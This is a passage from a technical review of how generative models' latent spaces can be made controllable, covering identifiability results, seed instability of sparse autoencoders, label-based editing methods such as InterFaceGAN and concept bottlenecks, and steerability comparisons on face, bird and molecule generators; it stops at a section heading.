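Principal component analysis finds two axes. Along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, size and brightness rise together, and the variance is $(1+1+1.2)/2 = 1.6$. Along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, one rises while the other falls, and the variance is $(1+1-1.2)/2 = 0.4$. Neither is a domain axis, so an astronomer would have to move 0.71 units along both to change size alone by one unit.

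With independent standard normal factors, every direction has the same variance, so PCA has no unique axes. Here the variances differ, so the axes are well defined, and more galaxies would only confirm them. A repeatable axis can therefore still be the wrong one. The strength of the correlation doesn't change the axes either. A correlation of 0.1 would give the same ones, with variances of 1.1 and 0.9.

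The axes depend on the units. If the astronomer records size in units half as large, every size doubles and its variance becomes 4. The galaxies are the same, but the leading component is now about $(0.94, 0.33)$ and correlates at 0.99 with size and 0.70 with brightness, compared with 0.89 for each before. In a trained latent space, the units result from the architecture and the training run, and nobody chose them.

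A method that looks for independent variables instead of directions of high variance can't recover the astronomer's axes either, because size and brightness are correlated. Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation gives two uncorrelated variables with equal variance. If the original variables were jointly normal, any rotation of these two would meet the independence requirement equally well.

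### Choosing a good model without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice, using a slightly smaller version of the experiment mentioned earlier. They trained more than 12,000 models with six label-free, VAE-based methods on seven image datasets with known factors. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, and rated the results with six disentanglement scores.

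On average, the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, while the team attributes 41% to the random seed. In many cases, a poor setting with a lucky seed beat a good setting with an unlucky one. Stronger penalties generally made the latent variables less correlated, as intended, when the team sampled codes from the encoder's distribution. But people usually work with the mean of that distribution, where stronger penalties generally made the variables more correlated.

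A developer without labels needs some way to pick a good model from such a collection, and the team tried three:

- **A general rule.** No method was consistently best, and no strategy for setting the penalty worked throughout.
- **A score that needs no labels.** Reconstruction error, the KL term and similar quantities showed no clear relationship with disentanglement.
- **Settings from another dataset.** The team picked the best setting on a labelled dataset and used it on a different one. It did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the disentanglement score changed too. Blind choice would give about 50%.

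Even with a good setting, the developer could not tell good seeds from bad ones. A collection of 50 models may well contain one with clean controls for size and brightness, but the developer would need examples with measured sizes and brightnesses to find it.

The study used only VAEs, mostly on toy images, and fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so a method might have done better with other values. But the difficulty also arises in GANs, where searches by Khrulkov and colleagues gave uneven results.

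### Help from auxiliary variables

Researchers have responded to the theorem by adding assumptions. The classical example is linear independent component analysis, which assumes that the data are a linear, invertible mixture of independent factors. This method recovers the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian (Cunningham, 2026, *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*).

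Two independent factors, each spread evenly over the same range around zero, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and ICA can reject them. Two independent standard normal factors form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so ICA cannot tell the original axes from rotated ones. Images are not linear mixtures, however, and a nonlinear generator can bend the square so that the new coordinates mix the factors but are still independent.

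An auxiliary variable $u$, some extra fact recorded with each example, can remove the ambiguity. Suppose $u$ records whether a galaxy is nearby or distant, and that size and brightness are independent normal variables within each group. Among nearby galaxies both have a variance of 1. Among distant ones, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has 1. The 45-degree rotation gives independent variables for the nearby group, but for the distant group their covariance is

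$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z_2)-\mathrm{Var}(z_1)}{2} = \frac{1-4}{2} = -1.5,$$

which is a correlation of −0.6. A model that must have independent factors in both groups cannot use the rotated axes.

The best-known nonlinear method of this kind is the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2020. It assumes that the factors are independent once $u$ is known and their distributions change with $u$ in enough different ways. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the model recovers the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

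Both assumptions can fail on real data. Size and brightness may remain correlated among galaxies at the same distance. The auxiliary variable may also affect too few factors. If the galaxies had a third normal factor whose variance matched that of brightness in both groups, rotating those two factors into each other would not change the distribution of the data. As Cunningham points out, some settings have no auxiliary information. Where it exists, it is a form of supervision, though often easier to obtain than measurements of the property itself.

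### Assumptions about the generator

Other results restrict how the factors act on the output. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume functional orthogonality: a small change in one factor alters the output in a direction at right angles to the change from any other factor. For a generator $f$, this means

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad\text{for } i\neq j,$$

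at every point. A further condition limits what can happen when several factors vary together. The guarantee then takes two forms. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data identify them up to order and a separate rescaling of each. If they are dependent, they are still identifiable provided that each has a limited range and every combination of values can occur.

Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to show why the condition on combinations is needed. One can describe the position by distances along the two sides, or by distance and angle from a fixed point. Both descriptions satisfy orthogonality, but on a rectangular field only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values, so the theory selects them.

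The team tested the theory on 720 normalizing flows trained on synthetic data. Flows trained with a penalty for violating orthogonality often recovered the true factors almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent, while flows trained without it consistently failed. The data satisfied the theory's assumptions by construction, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data satisfy them.

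A separate experiment helps explain why VAEs disentangle. An ordinary VAE encoder models the uncertainty in each latent variable separately, which indirectly pushes the decoder towards orthogonality. Giving a β-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution, which removes that pressure, reduced its mutual information gap from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3D Shapes and from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites.

Galaxies show how the assumption can fail. Let $F$ be a galaxy's total light, $r$ its radius and $\varphi$ a fixed light profile, so that the image at position $q$ is

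$$I(q) = \frac{F}{r^2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{q}{r}\right).$$

Treating the image as continuous and summing over all positions gives

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial F}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial r} = -\frac{F}{r^3}\int \varphi^2,$$

which is not zero. Adding light brightens the centre, while enlarging the galaxy at fixed total light dims it, so the two changes partly oppose each other. One pair that does satisfy orthogonality is $r$ and $F/r$. With those controls, doubling the radius also doubles the total light. The condition on combinations can fail as well, for example if a survey cannot detect very large, faint galaxies.

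*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) assumes nothing about how the factors correlate and relies only on where they act. In the simplest version, each factor affects its own set of pixels, with no overlap, and no factor can be split into parts that act on separate pixels. Any learned generator whose latent blocks also act on separate pixels then recovers the true factors, up to order and an invertible transformation within each factor. This holds near each point, and the paper gives further conditions for extending it to the whole latent space.

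This fits a scene with several objects that do not overlap. A shadow or a reflection breaks the assumption, because two objects then affect the same pixel. Another version allows partial overlap, as long as neither factor's pixels include all of the other's. But it also requires a further technical condition and a learned generator at least as sparse as the true one, meaning that its latent variables affect no more pixels in total. Size and brightness are hard to fit into either version, because each property changes nearly every pixel of the galaxy. Under this theory, a model might separate one galaxy from its neighbour but leave the size and brightness of each mixed together.

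*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relies on causal minimality, a preference for the simplest causal model that explains the data. It arranges visual concepts in levels, where high-level concepts such as "bicycle" are formed from parts such as wheels and handlebars. The main assumption is that the links between levels are sparse enough to single out each part. If cars and bicycles have only wheels in common, those two concepts together single out the wheel. The image must also contain all the information about the concepts, and changes in the higher-level concepts must affect the parts in sufficiently varied ways. Under these assumptions, a learned model with no more links than the true one recovers every concept separately, up to order and an invertible rescaling. The proof uses text paired with the images as the auxiliary variable, so the guarantee does not apply to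 images alone.

This assumption also fails when the data lacks some combinations of concepts. Kong and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which knights and horses always appear together. A model trained on it would learn them as one concept, and no control could remove the horse while keeping the knight.

To apply the theory, they train sparse autoencoders on a diffusion model's activations at three denoising steps and use a causal discovery algorithm to link the features. Features from the noisiest step affected larger areas of the image than those from later steps, as the proposed hierarchy predicts. But nobody knows the true concepts inside a text-to-image model, so the experiments can show that the features are useful, but not that they are the unique set in the theorem. The number of active features also needs tuning, because too many made the graph of concepts dense and hard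 to interpret, while too few left it unable to explain how the model generates a cat's face.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

If an SAE recovered a unique set of features, retraining it should give the same set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

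Features have no fixed order, so a matching algorithm paired the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other. It was run once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, on average about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

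Many of the unmatched features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE was unrelated. Features that appeared under more seeds tended to be easier to interpret, but a single training run evidently misses many features that a person would recognise.

The instability depends on the SAE's design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

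Low reconstruction error does not guarantee stable features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will make the features agree if, among other conditions, the features are identifiable and training finds the best solution. Either of these conditions may not hold here. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many local optima.

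*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) points to the same kind of ambiguity as the 45-degree rotation. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one shared plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. For the other 20, they found similar planes but different axes within them. Such ambiguity is therefore enough to produce unstable features, but the test doesn't show that it explains all the instability in real language models.

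A feature that appears with one training seed but not another can still be useful for control if adding its direction makes the model write about the requested topic. But the feature's number and description apply only to that one SAE. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and adds that frequent, clear features tend to recur while rare or context-specific ones vary. This is inconvenient for specialists because the properties they want to control are often rare in general text.

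### What identification leaves open

Even if all the assumptions hold and training finds the identified factors, the user still does not know which latent variable represents which factor, or in what units. Most of the guarantees allow each variable to be rescaled by any invertible function, so the variable for a galaxy's radius might equal the radius cubed, or decrease as the radius grows. In the first case, moving the variable from 1 to 8 doubles the radius from 1 to 2, but the next equal step, from 8 to 15, raises the radius only to about 2.5. Measuring the radius in a modest number of outputs is enough to find the right variable and calibrate it.

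A more serious problem is that the identified factors may not be the ones the domain uses. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, every distance from the centre occurs at every angle, so Simon and colleagues' rule selects distance and angle instead of two perpendicular coordinates. This answer would be correct and unique but inconvenient for an engineer whose instruments work in perpendicular coordinates, and more unlabelled data would not change it. To move the ball in a straight line, the engineer would usually have to change distance and angle together, and working out how requires measurements of the property they want to control.

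Finally, feature names come from people or from language models trained on human writing. A language model's descriptions of Paulo and Belrose's SAE features predicted where those features were active with an average accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so a typical description captures only part of what a feature responds to. When Kong and colleagues adjusted a feature they had labelled "Full face", a cat's fur pattern also changed.

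## Using labels to align a trained model's latent space with named properties

Even after a perfect label-free search, the user has to measure outputs to learn which variable corresponds to the radius. A developer can instead use such measurements from the start by freezing the trained generator, labeling a sample of its outputs, and computing the axis that best fits the labels. This axis is already matched to a named property, though moving along it may still change other properties.

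### A boundary in latent space

InterFaceGAN, the simplest method of this kind, edits a face by moving its code $z$ perpendicular to a flat boundary. The edited code is $z' = z + \alpha n$, where $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and $\alpha$ sets how far the code moves. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, applied the method to two face generators, PGGAN and StyleGAN. For each property, they selected the 10,000 generated faces with the highest classifier scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then used 70% of these to fit the boundary and the rest to test it. This selection leaves out ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces, which the classifier may get wrong.

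The method assumes that a face's score is proportional to its code's distance from the boundary, $f(g(z)) = \lambda\, n^\top z$, so an edit of size $\alpha$ adds $\lambda\alpha$ to the score. In PGGAN, the boundaries for five properties classified at least 95% of held-out extreme faces correctly. Across 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. Some of the drop comes from unreliable labels on ambiguous faces, but a flat boundary probably also fits typical faces less well than extreme ones.

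When an edit moved a code more than about 5 units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. For a code $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signed distance from the boundary, $n^\top z$, is also standard normal, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units away.

The property doesn't have to be labelled in the training data. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary for image quality, and repaired some of the flaws by moving latent codes across it.

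### Subtracting a correlated property

Making a PGGAN face older also tended to make it more masculine. In their longer paper, Shen and colleagues report that moving codes along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50 and the male score by 0.35. The cosine of the angle between the age and gender directions is 0.49, so they are not at right angles. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unit vectors in the age and gender directions, moving a code by $\alpha$ along $n_1$ changes the gender score by $\lambda_2\,\alpha\, n_1^\top n_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the change in gender score per unit moved along $n_2$.

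The remedy is to subtract the part of the age direction that points along the gender direction:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2.$$

Since $n_2^\top n_1' = 0$, moving along $n_1'$ leaves the gender score unchanged, as long as the linear assumption holds. It also changes age less, because $n_1^\top n_1' = 1 - 0.49^2 = 0.76$, so the same $\alpha$ produces 76% of the original change. To hold several properties fixed, one subtracts from $n_1$ its projection onto the span of their directions.

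Editing one property can change a second more than editing the second changes the first, because $\lambda$ differs between properties. Making a PGGAN face older barely changed its glasses score, but adding glasses raised its age score considerably.

These correlations come from the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. The generated faces had nearly the same correlations as the photographs, and the directions reflected them. Pose and smile were almost independent of the other properties, so their directions needed little correction.

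Projection preserves only the properties that the developer has labels for. When the team changed gender while preserving age and glasses, the hair in one image blended into the background. They suggest adding a background classifier, which would provide another direction to subtract.

### Critics and sliders

InterFaceGAN moves every code in the same direction. Engel, Hoffman and Roberts (2017) had used a more flexible edit in *Latent Constraints*. They trained a small network, called a critic, to predict attributes from the latent codes of a finished VAE, and a second critic to distinguish the codes of real images from random codes. To edit an image, they adjusted its code by gradient ascent until it satisfied both critics.

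They also trained a network to make such shifts in one step, with an optional penalty on the distance moved. Without the penalty, a separate classifier identified the requested attributes correctly 94.2% of the time, slightly more often than on real test images, possibly because the generated features were exaggerated. With the penalty, accuracy was 92.8%, but the average squared shift was almost five times smaller and the images were more diverse. Training their smallest network took about 2,900 times less computation per step than training the VAE.

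For text-to-image models, prompts can replace labelled examples. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a low-rank adapter for each property, the same kind of addition to the weights that SliderSpace later used without labels. For an age slider, the target prompt $c_t$ might be "person", with $c_+$ for "old" and $c_-$ for "young". Training moves the model's noise estimate $\epsilon(x,c_t)$ towards

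$$\epsilon(x,c_t) + \eta\sum_{p}\big[\epsilon(x,(c_+,p)) - \epsilon(x,(c_-,p))\big],$$

where each $p$ names something to preserve, such as a particular race. Because $p$ appears in both prompts, its own effect should largely cancel.

For properties that are hard to describe in words, the team trains the adapter on pairs of images, so that a negative setting reproduces one image of each pair and a positive setting reproduces the other. A slider trained this way for eye size enlarged the average eye area by a factor of 2.75.

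In the team's tests, sliders generally made stronger edits than an earlier prompt-based editor and changed the rest of the image less. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It divides the change in the target property's score by the average change in the scores of other properties. For smiling, the slider's ratio was 0.95, compared with 0.68 for encoding and rebuilding the image with no edit. That test used only 32 images, but it suggests that sliders can have substantial side effects.

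Later work has mostly reduced the training or data that sliders need. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training and also covers audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains one adapter on a very small set of paired images, and the sign of the adapter's scale determines whether the lights in a scene turn on or off.

### A concept layer inside a frozen generator

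The concept layer of Ismail and colleagues has to be trained together with its generator. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, insert one into a generator whose training is finished. They split the generator into two parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, so that it produces the image $x = g_2(g_1(z))$. Between the parts they place a concept-bottleneck autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$:

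$$w = g_1(z), \qquad c = E(w), \qquad w' = D(c), \qquad x' = g_2(w').$$

The vector $c$ contains one logit for each option of a named property, so a yes-or-no property has two, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and hair colour has several. A logit is a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability. Another 40 numbers form the unknown channel. After training, some of these responded to sunglasses and earrings, which were not among the named properties.

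Training updates only $E$ and $D$, using images from the generator. A labelling model $M$ assigns pseudo-labels $\hat y = M(x)$ to these images. The losses fall into three groups.

The reconstruction losses keep the generator working when its activations pass through the new layer:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \|w-w'\|^2 + \|x-x'\|^2.$$

The concept loss is the same cross-entropy that Ismail and colleagues use, with pseudo-labels as the targets:

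$$L_{\text{con}} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y,\, E(w)).$$

These losses don't teach the decoder what to do when a user changes $c$. The intervention losses therefore rehearse an edit. At each step, the program picks a property at random and changes its logits to obtain $\tilde c$. It decodes the result into $\tilde w = D(\tilde c)$ and $\tilde x = g_2(\tilde w)$, and changes the same property in the pseudo-labels to obtain $\tilde y$. Training then minimises

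$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{CE}(\tilde y,\, M(\tilde x)) + \mathrm{CE}(\tilde y,\, E(\tilde w)).$$

The left-hand term is small when the labelling model detects the requested change in the image. The right-hand term is small when the encoder can recover the change from the edited activations. Both terms also penalise side effects on the other named properties, because their labels in $\tilde y$ stay the same. They also discourage the decoder from taking the edited property from the unknown channel, because that channel does not change during the edit.

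The edit swaps two logits. If the encoder gives "smiling" a logit of −0.4 and "not smiling" 2.1, the predicted probability of a smile is 0.08. Swapping the logits raises it to 0.92. The user doesn't have to choose a strength, and the new values stay within the range that the decoder usually receives. But a swap does little when the predicted probability is near 0.5. With logits of 0.1 and 0.2, it barely changes $c$, so the image probably won't change much either.

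Steerability also depends on where the autoencoder is placed in the generator. In one small GAN, steerability was 47.3% with the autoencoder near the middle and 27.1% with it close to the output, where the edit has less influence on the image.

### Editing by optimisation

Kulkarni and colleagues propose a second kind of edit, which uses the encoder but not the decoder. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the encoder predict the requested properties $c^*$:

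$$w^* = w + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(c^*,\, E(w+\delta)\big).$$

The bound prevents each entry of $w$ from changing by more than $\epsilon$, which was set to 0.1. The whole vector can move farther, by $0.1\sqrt{512} \approx 2.3$ units if all 512 entries change by 0.1. Raising $\epsilon$ made edits succeed more often but worsened image quality.

This generalises InterFaceGAN. If the encoder computed a single linear score $n^\top w$, the best permitted change to $w$ would be $\epsilon$ times the sign of each entry of $n$, and it would be the same for every image. A nonlinear encoder's gradient varies with $w$, so the edit differs from image to image.

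On StyleGAN2 faces, the optimised edit raised steerability from 40.3% to 61.7% and preserved image quality. Passing activations through the autoencoder worsened FID from 7.66 to 9.52, whereas optimised edits, which go straight to $g_2$, gave 7.67. Ten optimisation steps worked about as well as fifty and added roughly 11 milliseconds to the 170 that a batch of 64 images takes.

Since this edit does not need the decoder, the team also tested an encoder on its own, which they call a concept controller and train only on the concept loss. For StyleGAN2, training took 6 GPU-hours instead of 14, and steerability was 68.0%. The controller loses the concept layer's transparency because the generator no longer depends on the named properties, though a user can still read the controller's predictions of them.

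The search procedure comes from adversarial attacks, so an edit might change the encoder's output as intended without visibly changing the image. Kulkarni and colleagues checked for this by measuring steerability with a separate classifier and asking people to judge about 100 images per property and method. The controller scored 77% on both measures for smiling. It scored 27% with the classifier and 20% with people for changing a face to female. The sample is small, but some of those edits may have worked on the classifier but not on people.

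Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that adding a smile could also change the hair colour without affecting the steerability score.

### How much depends on the labels

These methods get all their information about a property from the labelling model. Kulkarni and colleagues compared three kinds of labelling model on StyleGAN2 faces, using eight yes-or-no properties. The zero-shot model, CLIP, compared each image with the names of the properties and needed no labelled examples. The few-shot model was CLIP adapted with 128 labelled photographs. The supervised models were classifiers trained on annotated photographs.

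| Source of pseudo-labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability, logit swap | Steerability, optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.26% | 20.61% | 29.23% |
| 128 labelled images | 76.08% | 21.51% | 38.73% |
| Supervised classifiers | 86.04% | 40.27% | 61.66% |

Concept accuracy is the share of the encoder's predictions that match those of supervised classifiers. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the encoder trained on zero-shot labels had learned the properties only roughly.

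The 128 labelled photographs raised the success rate of optimised edits by more than nine percentage points but hardly improved the logit swap. Supervised labels roughly doubled both success rates compared with zero-shot labels. Part of that gain may come from the evaluation, because the classifier that measured steerability was also trained on human annotations. Supervised pseudo-labels probably follow the same conventions as those annotations, such as what counts as high cheekbones, while CLIP's labels may follow different ones.

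Better labels also reduced the need for the intervention losses. These losses raised the steerability of the logit swap from 6.5% to 20.6% with zero-shot labels, but only from 38.7% to 40.3% with supervised labels.

By comparison, training on 40 properties instead of 8 with the few-shot labels barely changed accuracy and steerability on the original eight.

Average label accuracy can hide a property with poor labels. Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model to label videos of people talking, and compared its labels with human annotations on 100 samples. The labels were correct 100% of the time for sex, 84% for hair colour and 63% for shirt colour. A developer should therefore check each property's labels before fitting an axis to them.

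However, accurate labels do not guarantee control. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, attached a concept controller to a frozen VAE that generates small molecules. The properties were chemical substructures, such as a four-membered ring, which software can detect exactly. The controller predicted the substructures in generated molecules with only 64% to 77% accuracy. Attempts to add a substructure succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, and attempts to remove one 35% to 45%.

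The generator accounts for some of these failures. About a quarter of its molecules were chemically invalid even without edits, and Balaji and colleagues counted every invalid result as a failed edit. Requests for impossible combinations of substructures don't seem to be the main problem, because the controller did worse when the researchers requested only combinations found in the training data, adding the target in 5% to 9% of cases.

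### Matching variables to labels

If a model already has separate latent variables for different factors, labels can be used to identify which variables encode which factor. Barami and colleagues automate this in two ways. The first method trains a classifier to predict each factor from the latent code, then selects the variables that contribute most to the prediction. The second repeats their swap test with many groups of variables and uses a trained judge to determine which factor each swap changed.

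The classifier method is faster, but only the swapping method tests the decoder. The swapping method can also detect variables that act together. On one model, matching automatically instead of by hand raised the score for swapping factors from 0.69 to 0.70 and the score for sampling new values from 0.67 to 0.71. These gains are small, so the main benefit is saving labour.

Researchers can also use labels to select or add features in a sparse autoencoder. He and colleagues do this for diffusion models, and Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues do it for an image encoder in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

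Matching latent variables to named properties cannot separate factors that the model has mixed together. When Barami and colleagues trained their best model on real videos of talking faces and swapped the variables that represented sex, the result was blurry and the background changed too.

### What labels cannot repair

Editing a latent code can only yield outputs that the frozen generator is able to produce. When Shen and colleagues edited faces to look younger, PGGAN, trained on photographs of celebrities, could not produce children's faces, whereas StyleGAN, trained on a more varied collection, could. More accurate age labels would not have helped PGGAN, because children's faces were outside its range.

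The same limit applies to combinations of properties. Suppose a galaxy generator has learned one variable that raises size and brightness together, and no other variable affects either. Labels for size and labels for brightness then give the same direction, $n_1 = n_2$. Subtracting the projection leaves

$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2 = n_1 - n_1 = 0,$$

so there is no direction left for changing size alone. If the cosine between the directions is 0.99 instead of 1, a direction remains, but a code has to move about seven times as far along it to produce the original change in size. Such a long move may well take the code into a region where the generator produces poor images.

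Projection can fail to separate two properties even when the generator can vary them independently. In StyleGAN's second latent space, which contains the $w$ codes, the directions for age and glasses are almost at right angles, so projection has almost nothing to subtract. Yet moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.54 and the glasses score by 0.20. Shen and colleagues conclude that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that already includes glasses. But in the original space of $z$ codes, projection separated the two properties. The generator can therefore make a face older without adding glasses, but moving along the straight age direction in the second space doesn't do this. A nonlinear classifier, as in the concept controller, might find a better edit.

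Evidence from medical images also suggests that the best path may be curved. In *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space*, TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel (2025) began generating a normal chest X-ray, then switched to a prompt for a medical finding, varying the denoising step at which they switched. The resulting latent codes did not lie on a straight line from the original. This is only weak evidence that a straight direction would fail, because switching earlier also changed the patient's anatomy, which may explain part of the curve.

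TehraniNasab and colleagues first turned the labels of a chest X-ray collection into captions and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them, rather than using a frozen general-purpose generator. A developer may need to do the same if the generator has never learned the property. A simple test is to label a large random sample of outputs and look for the wanted combination, such as large but faint galaxies. If a few turn up, a better edit may reach them, but if none do, the developer probably needs to train the generator further on examples that contain the combination.

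## The two routes compared on image generators

Kulkarni and colleagues come closest to directly comparing adding controls during training with adding them afterwards. They scored their post hoc concept layer on a test that Ismail and colleagues had designed for concept layers built in during training. The images came from CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CUB (bird photographs).

### The test and its results

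Ismail and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept on real photographs and required at least 98% accuracy on held-out ones. For each concept, the test has three steps:

1. Draw random latent codes, generate an image from each, and keep 1,000 codes whose images lack the concept.
2. Switch the concept on and generate the images again.
3. Run the classifier on the new images. Steerability is the share in which it now detects the concept.

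The table shows average steerability on CelebA with eight concepts. Ordinary conditioning is a conditional GAN in the left column and classifier-free guidance in the right column.

| Method | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Built-in concept layer | 25.6% | 13.8% |
| Post hoc methods | 47.1% with a logit swap, 59.9% with optimised edits | 23.1% to 41.8% |

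On faces, the post hoc scores are 1.7 to 3 times the built-in ones. On birds, with ten concepts, three methods scored similarly for plain edits: 19.9% for the post hoc edit, 21.3% for the built-in layer, and 18.5% for ACGAN, an older conditional GAN whose discriminator must also identify the label.

The eight face concepts were the most evenly balanced of CelebA's 40. When Ismail and colleagues trained on all 40, their built-in GAN layer fell only from 25.6% to 23.1%, while the conditional GAN fell from 8.7% to 2.9% and ACGAN from 9.2% to 1.2%. Their conclusion that conditional models degrade dramatically as concepts are added holds only for the GANs among them. Classifier-free diffusion fell from 7.2% to 5.1%, which is within the spread between training runs, and a conditional VAE fell from 5.9% to 5.3%. The post hoc layer's steerability on the original eight concepts also barely changed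 with all 40.

Scores varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. The built-in GAN layer scored 53.7% for changing a face to male, but only 9.8% for high cheekbones and 8.2% for an open mouth. ACGAN did slightly better on the last two, with 11.8% and 13.5%.

Human judgements of the concept controller's edits were close to the classifier's, which broadly supports the post hoc scores. Human and classifier results for the built-in layer differ much more. Ismail and colleagues changed gender and smile in 50 images from their concept-layer VAE, inspected the results themselves, and found that 87% matched the request. The same kind of model scored 14.3% for male and 19.4% for smiling in the classifier test. The inspection used random images, some of which may have matched the request already, while the classifier test used only images that lacked the concept. Even so, the gap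 is large enough that it is unclear how well the built-in layer works.

### Are the scores comparable?

Kulkarni and colleagues copied the scores for the built-in layer from the earlier paper because they could not reproduce them. This difficulty is a practical disadvantage of the built-in method. But because the scores were copied, the two kinds of layer did not run on the same generator and code, so some of the difference may come from the implementation.

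The two teams also averaged over different targets. Ismail and colleagues only switched concepts on, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues averaged over 16 targets, the presence and absence of each of the eight properties. This difference could account for part of the post hoc lead, because removing something can be easier than adding it. In the molecule experiments by Balaji and colleagues, removing a substructure succeeded more often than adding one for every type of control, by 9 to 30 percentage points, though faces may behave differently.

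The post hoc route's lead also depends on good labels. With zero-shot labels, the logit swap on StyleGAN2 faces scored 20.6%, below the built-in layer's 25.6%, although the two scores come from different generators. A developer without a good labelling model may not get the advantage shown in the table.

The fair comparison between layers is 47.1% against 25.6%, without optimised edits. Optimised edits raise the 47.1% to 59.9%, but that gain is not really evidence about when to add the layer, because a developer could also attach a concept controller to a generator with a built-in layer and make the same kind of edit.

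More seriously, Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure side effects outside the known concepts. This could favour the stronger method, because a larger change to the activations is more likely both to produce the requested concept and to disturb something else. When Balaji and colleagues varied the permitted size of an optimised edit, they found that success on the target concept came at the expense of the other concepts.

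### Image quality and training cost

The built-in layer did little harm to image quality. Adding it to StyleGAN2 raised the FID from 9.0 to 9.1 on CelebA and from 16.4 to 16.7 on birds. A diffusion model's FID rose from 9.1 to 9.3, and a VAE's improved slightly, from 8.4 to 8.2. But without the unknown channel, the concept-layer GAN's FID rose to 44.1.

The post hoc autoencoder raised StyleGAN2's FID by 1.86, to 9.52. The built-in layer reduced image quality less, judging by the change in FID from each method's own base model. That change is a better guide than the final scores, because the post hoc 9.52 comes from the high-resolution version of CelebA and the built-in layer's 9.1 from images of 64 × 64 pixels. Optimised edits avoid nearly all of the post hoc autoencoder's loss of quality.

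Kulkarni and colleagues report training times of 14 GPU-hours for the post hoc autoencoder and 50 for the built-in method. The 14 hours exclude training the generator. The concept layer is a small part of the network, so suppose that training the generator alone also takes about 50 GPU-hours. A developer who starts from nothing then needs 64 GPU-hours for the post hoc route and 50 for the built-in one. Switching to a different set of concepts later raises the totals to 78 and 100. If someone else has already trained the generator, the post hoc route takes less compute from the start.

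The saving should be greater for large models, though no matched comparison is available. Ismail and colleagues needed 240 GPU-hours for a diffusion model with 155 concepts, such as artistic styles and famous people. Comparing that with the 14 hours would exaggerate the difference, because the diffusion model was a different type of model and had far more concepts.

### Why ordinary conditioning scores so low

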